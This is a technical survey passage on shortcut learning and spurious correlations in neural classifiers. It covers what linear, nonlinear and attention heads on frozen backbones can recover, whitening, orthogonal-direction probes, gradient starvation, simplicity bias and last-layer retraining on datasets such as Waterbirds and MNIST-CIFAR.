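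Heads missed 30.1% of the discordant positives in the chest images and 16.5% of the other positives. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also examined 263 positives that were discordant under most of the eleven networks. A single head missed 42.6% of these on average, and majority votes, averaged probabilities and similar combinations did about as badly. Classifying a case as positive if any head did so reduced the misses to 4.9%, but it also classified 88% of the negatives as positive, so the lower miss rate is weak evidence that the heads had complementary information.

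### What a more flexible head adds

If a linear head can't use the information in a backbone, the direct remedy is a more flexible head. For the toy backbone with features g and a·g, a head with one hidden layer of two units is enough. One unit outputs g + a·g when that sum is positive, the other outputs −(g + a·g) when the sum is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Adding the two outputs and subtracting 1 gives +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel in all four combinations.

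Nonlinear heads add a modest amount of computation. On a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, a head with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has about two million weights, compared with 2,049 for a linear head, but training can still use stored features. Attention heads mainly need more storage, since they use the features of every patch. A ViT-B has 196 patches with 768 numbers each, so storing them for all of ImageNet at two bytes per number takes about 390 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the class tokens. Storing the patches for the 4,795 Waterbirds training images takes less than 1.5 gigabytes.

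The more serious drawback is that a flexible head can also learn more rules that nobody intended. Suppose the toy backbone has a third feature for whether it is day or night, and the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand at both times. The images where animal and ground conflict then come in four kinds. Linear heads that fit the training labels can label those four kinds in seven ways, none of which matches the animal rule. A head with a hidden layer can label them in all 16 possible ways, which include the intended rule and eight more unintended ones. One of these labels by the animal during the day and by the ground at night. With two irrelevant features like time of day instead of one, there are 256 ways, and with three there are 65,536.

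Hewitt and Liang's grammar experiments show the same trade-off in a real network. In one task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Replacing the simplest probe with one that had a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but it raised accuracy on the matching control task more, from 82.4% to 93.0%. The drawback of flexible probes also appears in Xu and colleagues' theory, where the bound on the error in measuring usable information grows with the predictors' Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well they can fit random labels.

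In diversification, the disagreement term may even favour these additional rules. A rule that switches between animal and ground according to the time of day fits the training set perfectly and disagrees with the ground rule on half of the conflicting images. A small hidden layer should help, since ten units matched the accuracy of 1,000 on parts of speech. But that task had plentiful, unambiguous labels, so the researchers could check that shrinking the layer had not reduced accuracy.

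Attention heads can learn a different set of unintended rules, because they can pick out small details anywhere in an image. Muthyala and colleagues added dots with no medical meaning to X-rays. Heads on the class token couldn't detect the dots, so those heads couldn't have used them as a shortcut. But a head that reads individual patches could learn to diagnose a disease from a small mark left by one hospital's scanner, if that hospital treated most of the patients with the disease.

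On ImageNet, attention heads mostly seem to find the right region. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* reports that the queries concentrated on the labelled object, and that those focused most sharply on it contributed most to accuracy. But ImageNet shows many objects against varied backgrounds, which favours attention to the object during training. That advantage disappears if the object and background are completely correlated in the training images.

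## What if the concept is entangled with a spurious feature?

When the intended concept is entangled with a stronger spurious feature, a linear head may still be able to decode the concept by cancelling the spurious feature. But when the two are perfectly correlated in the training data, training favors heads that don't fully cancel the spurious feature.

### Cancelling the stronger feature

Let c be the intended concept and s the spurious feature, each +1 or −1. A backbone outputs two features,

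f₁ = s + noise and f₂ = s + 0.2c + noise,

where the two noises are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The concept only appears as a small shift in f₂, and f₂ alone can't reveal it because s moves f₂ five times as far.

Subtracting f₁ from f₂ removes s and leaves 0.2c plus the combined noise from both features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The sign of the result matches c about 92% of the time. The table compares this head with others that subtract less of f₁ or use f₁ alone.

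| Head | Accuracy when c and s agree (all training data) | Accuracy when c and s conflict |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100% | 0% |
| f₂ − 0.8·f₁ | 99.9% | 50% |
| f₂ − 0.9·f₁ | 98.7% | 77.1% |
| f₂ − f₁ | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The head that isolates the concept has the lowest training accuracy of the four. If the designers required every head to fit 99% of the training labels, they would reject this head. No linear head that met the requirement could get more than about 75% of the conflicting inputs right.

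The cross-entropy term in diversification has a similar effect. Suppose one head has learned s, and c and s are independent in the unlabelled data. A second head's answers are independent of the first's only if it removes s completely. But the mutual information between s and the answers of f₂ − 0.9·f₁ is already only about 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.69. Removing the rest of s improves the disagreement term only slightly and raises the training error from 1.3% to 7.9%, so training will probably stop before removing s completely unless the disagreement term has a large weight.

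A nonlinear head can do better because the sign of f₁ gives s almost without error. The head can subtract that value from f₂ instead of subtracting the noisy f₁, which leaves only one of the two noises and raises accuracy to 97.7% on all inputs. But this head still fits the training labels less well than a head that uses s alone.

### Why linear heads favour high-variance directions

In the example, heads based on s also need much smaller weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this matters. If some linear head separates the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the head with the smallest weights whose total for every training example has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

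On completely correlated data, the weights (0.41, 0.49) on f₁ and f₂ give an average weighted sum of 1 for the positive class. The head f₂ − f₁ needs weights of (−5, 5) to do the same, and the sum of its squared weights is 122 times as large.

For any set of features, let λₖ be the variance of the data along its k-th principal direction, and let vₖ be the standard deviation that this direction contributes to the head's output. The squared length of the weight vector is then

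‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore needs a hundred times the squared weight to make the same contribution. The same formula applies when the experimenter adds a penalty on squared weights, so the preference for high-variance directions doesn't depend on the data being perfectly separable.

Holstege and colleagues propose removing this preference by whitening the features before training the head. Whitening centres the data, rotates it to its principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every λₖ equals 1. Standardisation, which is more common, scales each original feature separately and leaves the correlations between them. Standardisation would hardly change the example, where f₁ and f₂ already vary by similar amounts and almost all the difficulty comes from their correlation.

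### What whitening can and cannot fix

Holstege and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the concept and the spurious feature have separate coordinates and are equally reliable, but the spurious coordinate is γ times larger. Many further features contain only noise. As the numbers of noise features and training examples grow, with more features than examples, the weights of the whitened max-margin head approach fixed values. The table shows results from their formula when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 times each feature's size. "Influence" is a feature's weight multiplied by its size.

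| Training examples on which the two agree | Influence of the concept | Influence of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 99.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| approaching 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The size factor γ has no effect on these values, so whitening removes the advantage of the larger feature. But the theorem excludes complete correlation, and the last row shows why. As the conflicting examples disappear, the two influences become equal and cancel on conflicting inputs, so the whitened head has no bias toward either the intended rule or the spurious one.

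Whitening wouldn't achieve even that in the two-feature example. When c and s always agree, the class averages are (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2). The training data contain only noise in the direction perpendicular to the line between these averages. Whitening would enlarge that noise but not make it predictive, so a head trained on the whitened features would still follow s.

Whitening can help a great deal on real data with some conflicting examples. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, froze it and trained new linear heads. Worst-group accuracy with whitened features was 13.5 percentage points higher than with unprocessed features and 23.6 points higher than with standardised ones. Whitening also helped on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

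On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. It shifted the head towards lower-variance directions, but these were no more robust. Whitening helps if the spurious feature has high variance and the concept doesn't, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not fit this pattern.

Whitening also helped on Waterbirds when the new head was trained on images balanced across groups, a method called Deep Feature Reweighting. The validation set that supplied these images had only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample of the four groups had at most 52 images for 2,048 features. Many different heads can fit so few images perfectly, and the bias toward high-variance directions still affects which one training finds.

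### Do low-variance directions contain the concept or noise?

If low-variance directions contain mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise. In the model that Holstege and colleagues analyse, the weights on noise features grow without limit as the number of features approaches the number of examples. To reduce this growth, they use an adjusted estimate of the variances instead of the raw variances.

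Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested how linear heads use low-variance directions when some labels are wrong. They extracted features of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from three frozen ImageNet networks, randomly changed up to 40% of the labels, and trained heads on only the d highest-variance principal components.

Using all or nearly all the components worked best when the labels were clean. With 40% wrong labels, a head on all 1,280 features of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, classified 49.0% of clean test images correctly. Keeping only about 60 components raised this to 85.0%, close to the 88.8% reached with clean labels. Projecting onto the same number of random directions gave smaller gains, so the improvement didn't come only from having fewer features.

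Wang and Zhang also found that the first 40 components accounted for at least 98.5% of the distances between class averages in all three networks, which suggests that the remaining directions mainly helped the heads fit wrong labels. But discarding those directions worked less well than keeping all the features and tuning the penalty on large weights with 1,000 correctly labelled images. For EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, the tuned head reached 85.9%, compared with 84.1% for a head on the best number of components, chosen with the same images.

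That penalty discourages a head from using low-variance directions, so the setting that protects it from wrong labels can also push it towards a spurious feature. The right setting depends on which of these problems the data have. Diversification normally assumes that labels are correct but ambiguous, which is closer to the case Holstege and colleagues study.

The class signal can also be misleading when features are entangled. Suppose c and s are independent in the two-feature example. The leading component accounts for 98.5% of the variance and about half of the class signal for c, but a head on that component alone would still follow s and predict c no better than chance. A head on the other component, which accounts for 1.5% of the variance, predicts c with about 92% accuracy. The class signal misses this difference because Wang and Zhang's measure uses the distance between class averages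 and ignores the variation within each class. CIFAR-10's categories also resemble those the networks learned to recognise in pretraining, so they may be unusually prominent in the features.

Results on Waterbirds are evidence that low-variance directions matter when a concept is entangled with a spurious feature. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained heads on a frozen ResNet-50 that they hadn't adapted to the dataset. Restricting the heads to the 20 leading components lowered overall accuracy only from 83.1% to 81.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.3%. The discarded directions helped little with typical images but much more when bird and background conflicted.

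### Separating the bird from the background

Darbinyan and colleagues first tried to remove the background by deleting individual features. Using outlines of the birds, they measured how strongly each feature depended on pixels inside and outside the bird, then kept the ones that depended most on the bird. With the best 100 features, worst-group accuracy rose to 67.7%. The method worked less well after they randomly rotated the features, so some of ResNet-50's individual features separate bird from background. They found no such separation in DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels.

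A linear transformation separated bird and background more effectively. The researchers trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the features to a new set of numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. One part of the new numbers predicts the bird, another predicts the background, and a third holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. The researchers also repeated images from the rare groups in the training data until all four groups had equal weight, because bird and background would otherwise have remained correlated.

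| Features given to the linear head | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ResNet-50 features | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| Best 100 individual features | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| First 20 components of the bird part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All features, head trained on balanced images | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The last row estimates what a linear head on these features can achieve. It differs from the first row by more than 20 points, which shows that the frozen backbone allowed a much better head than ordinary training found. A linear head could do better than this estimate, because Darbinyan and colleagues used one optimiser without a weight penalty and note that other training methods can find better heads.

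Keeping only the leading components had hurt before the separation, but it helped afterward. The autoencoder had removed much of the background from the bird part, so the directions with the most variance in that part now mostly represented birds.

A head trained on the autoencoder's complete output, including the background part, still did about six points better than one trained on the original features. This surprised the researchers, since a linear head on linearly transformed features can't express any function that a linear head on the original features couldn't. They suggest that the autoencoder lost some background information by chance. The change of coordinates could also explain the improvement, because rescaling directions, as whitening does, changes which head has the smallest weights.

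The autoencoder needs background labels and at least some images in which bird and background conflict. If bird and background were completely correlated, there would be no rare groups to repeat.

### Orthogonal directions and a small probe

If nobody can label the spurious feature, you can instead collect several predictive directions and decide later how to combine them. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this on a frozen backbone. It first uses a large source dataset to find d directions in feature space, each chosen to predict the source labels as well as possible while being orthogonal to the earlier ones. It then trains a small linear head on these directions with a few labelled examples from the target data, where the spurious correlation may not hold.

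Their theorem bounds the head's excess error by a sum of two main terms,

‖(I − Π)w*‖ + √(d/M),

leaving out constants and a term for confidence. Here w* is the best head for the target data, Π projects onto the chosen directions and M is the number of target labels. The bias term on the left measures how much of the best head lies outside the chosen directions. The variance term on the right reflects how hard it is to fit d weights to M labels. Going from 1,024 directions to 4 reduces the variance term by a factor of 16, but the bias increases if those 4 directions miss the intended concept.

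Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA matched this trade-off. A single direction worked well when the spurious correlation still held in the target data, but target data made up of the minority groups required more directions and more labels. On Living17, a set of animal photographs, the method reached 91.2% with one labelled image per class, compared with 87.1% for an ordinary linear head. With five per class, the scores were 99.2% and 98.8%. All the methods compared also used a labelled validation set from the target data to choose their settings, so in practice they would need more than one or five labels per class.

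In the two-feature example with complete correlation, the best first direction is (1, 1.2), and the second has to be (−1.2, 1). Together they cover the whole plane, so a small head on both can reproduce f₂ − f₁. But on the source data, the second direction predicts nothing. With 2,048 features, the source labels would give no basis for including it among the first few directions rather than any of the thousands that contain only noise.

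### Independent heads near the data manifold

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same changes in the input. The penalty for each pair is the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which show how each model's output responds to small changes in its input. A linear head's input gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty pushes the heads' weight vectors towards being at right angles to each other.

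Two heads can have weights at right angles and still follow the same rule. In the two-feature example, the heads f₁ and f₂ have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), but both follow s and give the same answers. Their answers would differ only if f₁ changed a lot while f₂ stayed the same, which never happens in the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* addresses this with a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the data manifold, the region of input space that natural images occupy. It approximates that region from unlabelled images, using either principal components or a small generative network.

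They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in training. Ordinary training used only the handwritten digit and averaged 62.5% accuracy over four tests, one for each picture. With the right-angle penalty alone, it took more than 32 models for any of them to learn something other than the digit. With both penalties, eight models averaged 76.2%, and 84.8% after further training on the image regions each had come to depend on. Models trained directly on the test conditions averaged 85.5%.

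Teney and colleagues also tried linear heads on frozen features, using tissue slides from several hospitals. The task was to detect tumours in images from hospitals that weren't in the training data.

| Training method for the linear heads | Best accuracy on new hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% |
| Right-angle penalty | 74.6% |
| Right-angle penalty after projection onto principal components | 81.6% |
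| The same, with further training and combination of heads | 82.5% |

Ordinary training gave almost the same accuracy with every random seed, as expected for linear heads on fixed features. The backbone therefore supported much better heads than the one ordinary training kept producing. Relative gains were similar with other pretrained networks, but final accuracy depended heavily on the network.

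These figures are for the best head, as chosen by an oracle. The best head for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another, and accuracy on the training hospitals did not predict which head would do best. Accuracy on 1% of the new images (fewer than 1,000) predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

Projecting onto the leading components clearly helped with the tissue slides, but it assumes that the discarded directions don't matter. In the two-feature example, keeping only the leading component would remove the concept. Whitening the features with balanced unlabelled data would be safer there. After whitening, two heads are at right angles exactly when their outputs are uncorrelated. This rules out the pair f₁ and f₂ but allows the pair f₁ and f₂ − f₁.

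### When a probe detects a correlated cue

Entanglement also makes it harder to check whether a backbone has the intended concept, because a probe can score well by detecting something else. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on a frozen ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran each probe on more images without the object and collected 50 false positives. A second probe learned to distinguish these from ordinary images without the object.

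The object never appeared in the second probes' training data, but they still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same scenes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy came from spurious cues.

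The experiment may overstate the problem. The original probe selected the false positives, so a second probe trained on them will tend to copy the first one's direction, even if the first probe detected only the object and made its mistakes because of random noise. The researchers also generated images that strongly activate each probe, which give more direct evidence. For "car", these showed road and vegetation. Probes trained to match the outline of the object depended less on the surroundings, but training them requires outlines as well as labels.

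In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to two frozen language models. They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's features as a larger set of numbers that are mostly zero. They then made positive sentiment and scientific subject matter increasingly correlated in the training sentences.

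Most of the autoencoders' features matched only one concept, which would normally count as successful separation. But changing a feature inside the language model often affected several concepts in its output. This matters less for diversification than for methods that edit a model's behaviour, because a head only has to predict a concept without changing the model.

The probes' outputs matched the true concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then became less accurate, though they still beat the sparse autoencoders up to about 0.9. One variant, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept its accuracy even at complete correlation, but such pairs provide information about how the concepts change that ordinary labelled examples don't.

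Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions, but a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough in principle. Under the whitening formula, one conflicting example in 200 is enough to give the concept three times the influence of the spurious feature. However, the formula assumes unlimited data and a concept as reliable as the spurious feature. The probes' performance declined at much weaker correlations, which suggests that a few conflicting examples will often be too few in practice.

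## Does training suppress the intended feature?

When a network classifies cows and camels by the background, you can't tell from its answers whether it still computes the animal features. With the toy features a and g, one network might have a backbone that computes both and a head with weights (0, 1), while another has a backbone that computes only g. Both give the same answer on every image, but a new head can recover the animal rule only from the first backbone. Telling them apart therefore requires training a new head or a probe on the frozen layers.

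### Networks that ignore a predictive feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how little a network's output can depend on a feature. They used data in which each feature's simplicity could be measured exactly, by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. A 5-slab feature alternates between the classes in five bands, so it needs four pieces.

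Shah and colleagues tested what a network relied on by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. When one linear feature and many 5-slab features all predicted the label perfectly, shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. The result held even with 249 complex features and a single simple one. Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

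The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable. In one test, a linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy and 7-slab features could give 100%, but the networks used only the linear feature and stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues also built MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that pairs each MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph of a car or truck. Four image networks trained on it used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone. Ensembles of independently trained networks didn't help on the synthetic data, because every member relied on the simplest feature.

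Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations had used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Shuffling tests also measure only the output, which is a more important limitation here.

Shah and colleagues' theorem does concern the hidden layer, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and d input coordinates. One coordinate is linear, one is a 3-slab (0 for one class, −1 or +1 for the other), and the rest are noise. After training, each hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate is roughly √d times as large as its weight on the slab coordinate. The slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values.

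These weights also limit what a new linear head could compute. When d is large, the linear coordinate almost always determines whether a hidden unit is on, and the output of a unit that is on is linear in the slab coordinate. For a given value of the linear coordinate, the head's output is then also linear in the slab coordinate, so it can't be positive at −1 and +1 but negative at 0. The hidden layer still encodes the slab coordinate, but a linear head can't decode the rule based on it.

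### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains how learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another. Let m be the network's output for an example multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so that a large m means a confident right answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.007 when m is 5. Each weight's update is proportional to this gradient times the size of the feature, so once one feature has raised m to 5, the example provides almost no gradient for learning any other.

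Suppose a linear head starts from zero weights, the background feature has size 1, the animal feature has size 0.2, and the two always agree. A feature's contribution to m grows with the square of its size, so the animal accounts for about 4% of m. When m reaches 5, the animal contributes only 0.19. If the head had trained for the same time on the animal alone, the animal would have contributed 1.65.

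*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the most common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues instead define it by the strength of features. In their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-class problem with two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled.

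The proof assumes a very wide network, whose internal features hardly change during training. Training only sets how much weight each feature gets, so none can disappear. The theorem therefore explains why a network gives a feature little weight, but a new head could still use that feature. In an ordinary deep network, the same shrinking gradient also trains the hidden layers, so a feature that takes several layers to compute may never form. The theorem doesn't cover this case.

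Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation didn't change this. A penalty on large outputs instead of large weights did. It stops m from growing and so preserves the gradient.

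Starvation is less severe if the training data include exceptions. Bird and background conflict in 240 of the 4,795 images in the ordinary Waterbirds training set, but in none of the Waterbirds-CC training images. A network that uses only the background gets those 240 images wrong, so they continue to provide a strong gradient towards the bird.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the intended feature survives in networks that seem to ignore it. In their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, they trained a whole network in the ordinary way, froze everything but the last layer, and trained a new linear head on a small set of examples balanced across groups. The set was small compared with the number of features, so they used a penalty that drives many weights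 to zero and averaged ten heads trained on different balanced subsets.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Group DRO, shown for comparison, trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

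| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The networks in the first two columns differ only in the last layer, so their features already supported a much better linear head. That head performed about as well as Group DRO, which trains every layer, though somewhat worse on MultiNLI.

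Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how often bird and background matched in the Waterbirds training images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

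Even after training on data in which bird type and background were completely correlated, the network recognised birds almost perfectly in images without a background. But all these networks started from ImageNet weights, so the result shows that training on Waterbirds left existing bird features largely intact. It is not evidence that such training would have created those features.

A better test of that question trained small ResNet-20 networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck in the bottom half. When the two halves were completely correlated, the networks used only the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear head on their frozen features could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the linear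 head worked well for all three.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a new head can recover the intended feature if the correlation is below 100% or the complexity gap is smaller than in MNIST-CIFAR. Diversification is designed for data with 100% correlation, so if the backbone has seen only the ambiguous data, whether a new head can recover the intended feature depends entirely on the complexity gap.

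Researchers disagree about how well the recovery works at 99%. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the new heads as almost matching the best possible accuracy. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, cite the same experiments as evidence of lost features. By their figures, the new head reached 94% on the clothes, compared with 97% for a network trained directly on balanced data. On cars and trucks it reached 81%, compared with 90%. The nine-point shortfall is a real loss, but it is much smaller than that of a network that uses only the digit and scores zero.

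### Features that training weakens

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear probes on frozen networks to compare what could be decoded from untrained and trained networks. In one of their datasets, each object has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Linear probes on an untrained network identified all three properties better than chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training the network to recognise one property made that property easier to decode and the other two harder, though probes could still identify those two better than chance.

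They then made two properties agree on every image, so that either was enough to predict the label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. Training sometimes left the neglected property less decodable than it had been with random weights, even though that property predicted the label perfectly.

Some of this suppression might come from the networks' narrow final layers. Hermann and Lampinen cut AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units each for this dataset, which leaves little room for features the task doesn't need. They list the effect of width as an open question, but width can't be the whole explanation, because they also found suppression in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in ResNet-50.

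Another experiment produced a more complete loss of the intended feature. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. One half contained an easy feature that a linear head could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature with the exclusive-or pattern. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. Five-layer networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

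Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that used it for their answers. Probes with hidden layers did little better, so the feature wasn't just stored in a nonlinear form. But a probe could still recover single input digits with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to was useless. The last hidden layer kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but lost the combination that predicted the label.

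Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, applied last-layer retraining to a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which the photograph determines whether the label is car, truck, cat or dog. In training, cars and cats were paired with the digit 1, and trucks and dogs with a different digit. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two labels, and the network only had to distinguish vehicles from animals to choose between them.

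When Du paired photographs and digits freely, the trained network labelled 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. The table compares this network, before and after retraining, with one trained on the photographs alone.

| Network | Correct label | Vehicle or animal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| The same, with a new last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs only | 87.75% | 98.30% |

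Retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Among answers that got vehicle or animal right, the retrained network chose the correct label 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs and 50% for guessing. Its ability to tell vehicles from animals, which training required, was intact, but its ability to tell apart the labels within each group was badly weakened because the digit had made it unnecessary.

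Du suggests that intermediate layers may have lost the information. A linear head can't establish this, because a more flexible head might have recovered more of it. The result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' conditions, since the correlation was complete and a handwritten digit is much simpler than a photograph. Du warns that such extreme effects may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

### What decides whether a feature survives

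Hermann and Lampinen's results on shape and colour conflict less with last-layer retraining than they appear to. The network always strengthened the property that determined the label over one that merely correlated with it. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, so we should expect the bird features to survive. If the two features were perfectly correlated, the labels would give the network no reason to strengthen one over the other.

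Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, make this precise for a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. In their model, y is the intended feature plus noise of standard deviation η_c. In training, the spurious feature is a copy of y plus noise of standard deviation η_s. At test time it is only the noise. The lowest training error comes from combining the two, with the intended feature getting a share of

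α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²).

The network therefore depends more on whichever feature is less noisy. If the intended feature has noise 0.1 and the spurious one 0.3, α is 0.9. If the noise levels are swapped, α is 0.1.

This share affects the hidden layer as well as the output. If a network is so narrow that its hidden layer passes on only one number, a mixture of the two features in these proportions, a new head can only rescale that number. When the intended feature has variance 1 and a share of 0.9, the head can recover 99.9% of that variance at test time. When the share is 0.1, it can recover only about 55%, because enlarging the number to recover the intended feature also enlarges the noise from the spurious one.

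Ye and colleagues prove similar results for wider hidden layers. When η_c is smaller than η_s, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + η_c²/η_s²) times the best possible error. In the favourable example, this limit is 11% above the best possible error. When η_c is much larger than η_s, the error can be many times the best possible. They estimate the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the bird and 5% for the background, which explains why retraining works well there.

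The same pattern appeared in image networks that started from ImageNet weights. On two-part images like those in MNIST-CIFAR, further training improved the accuracy of a new head if the intended feature was less noisy than the spurious one. If the intended feature was noisier, a new head was less accurate on the further-trained features than on the original ImageNet features. In that case, freezing the backbone from the start would have preserved a better set of hypotheses.

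To remedy this, they find the most prominent features without labels, freeze them, and then train the others with labels. On three datasets with spurious correlations, this method beat others by an average of 1.4, 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

Noise levels don't fully explain which feature a network learns. When the features are perfectly correlated and the labels are clean, both noise levels are zero and the formula for α is undefined. The formula also ignores difficulty, because all features are equally easy for a linear network to compute. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary strings, the hard feature was wrong 10% of the time and the easy one 20%, yet the networks relied on the easy one.

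Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, vary how long a network takes to learn each feature by changing the number of binary attributes the feature depends on. For example, the intended feature can be a parity of ten attributes and the spurious feature a parity of four. The two features agree in a chosen share of the examples, and a small two-layer network receives new examples throughout training.

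The network learned the intended feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The strength of the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Even with 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. With a limited training set, however, the delay led to worse final performance. Real networks have limited data and training time, so training may stop before they learn a feature they would eventually have learned.

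Qiu and colleagues also examined the network's hidden units. Some had large weights on the attributes of the spurious feature, and others gradually developed large weights on those of the intended feature. The spurious units remained after the network had learned the intended feature. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious units.

A new head does better when separate units carry the two features, because it can drop the spurious units without amplifying noise. In Ye and colleagues' linear model, the features share units, so the head can't fully separate them. Qiu and colleagues report similar learning patterns on Waterbirds and on two-part images, but a network pretrained on a million photographs may not separate the features as cleanly.

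### Shortcuts in contrastive pretraining

Diversification usually starts from a backbone pretrained on other data. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that pretraining may also suppress features that later tasks need, which would help explain why its benefits vary so much.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images in which shape and texture indicate different objects, such as the outline of one animal filled with the skin of another. The network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Freezing it and training a new head on restyled images without the original textures raised this only to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen features contained some information about shape, but the new head still classified mostly by texture, even though texture was useless in its training images.

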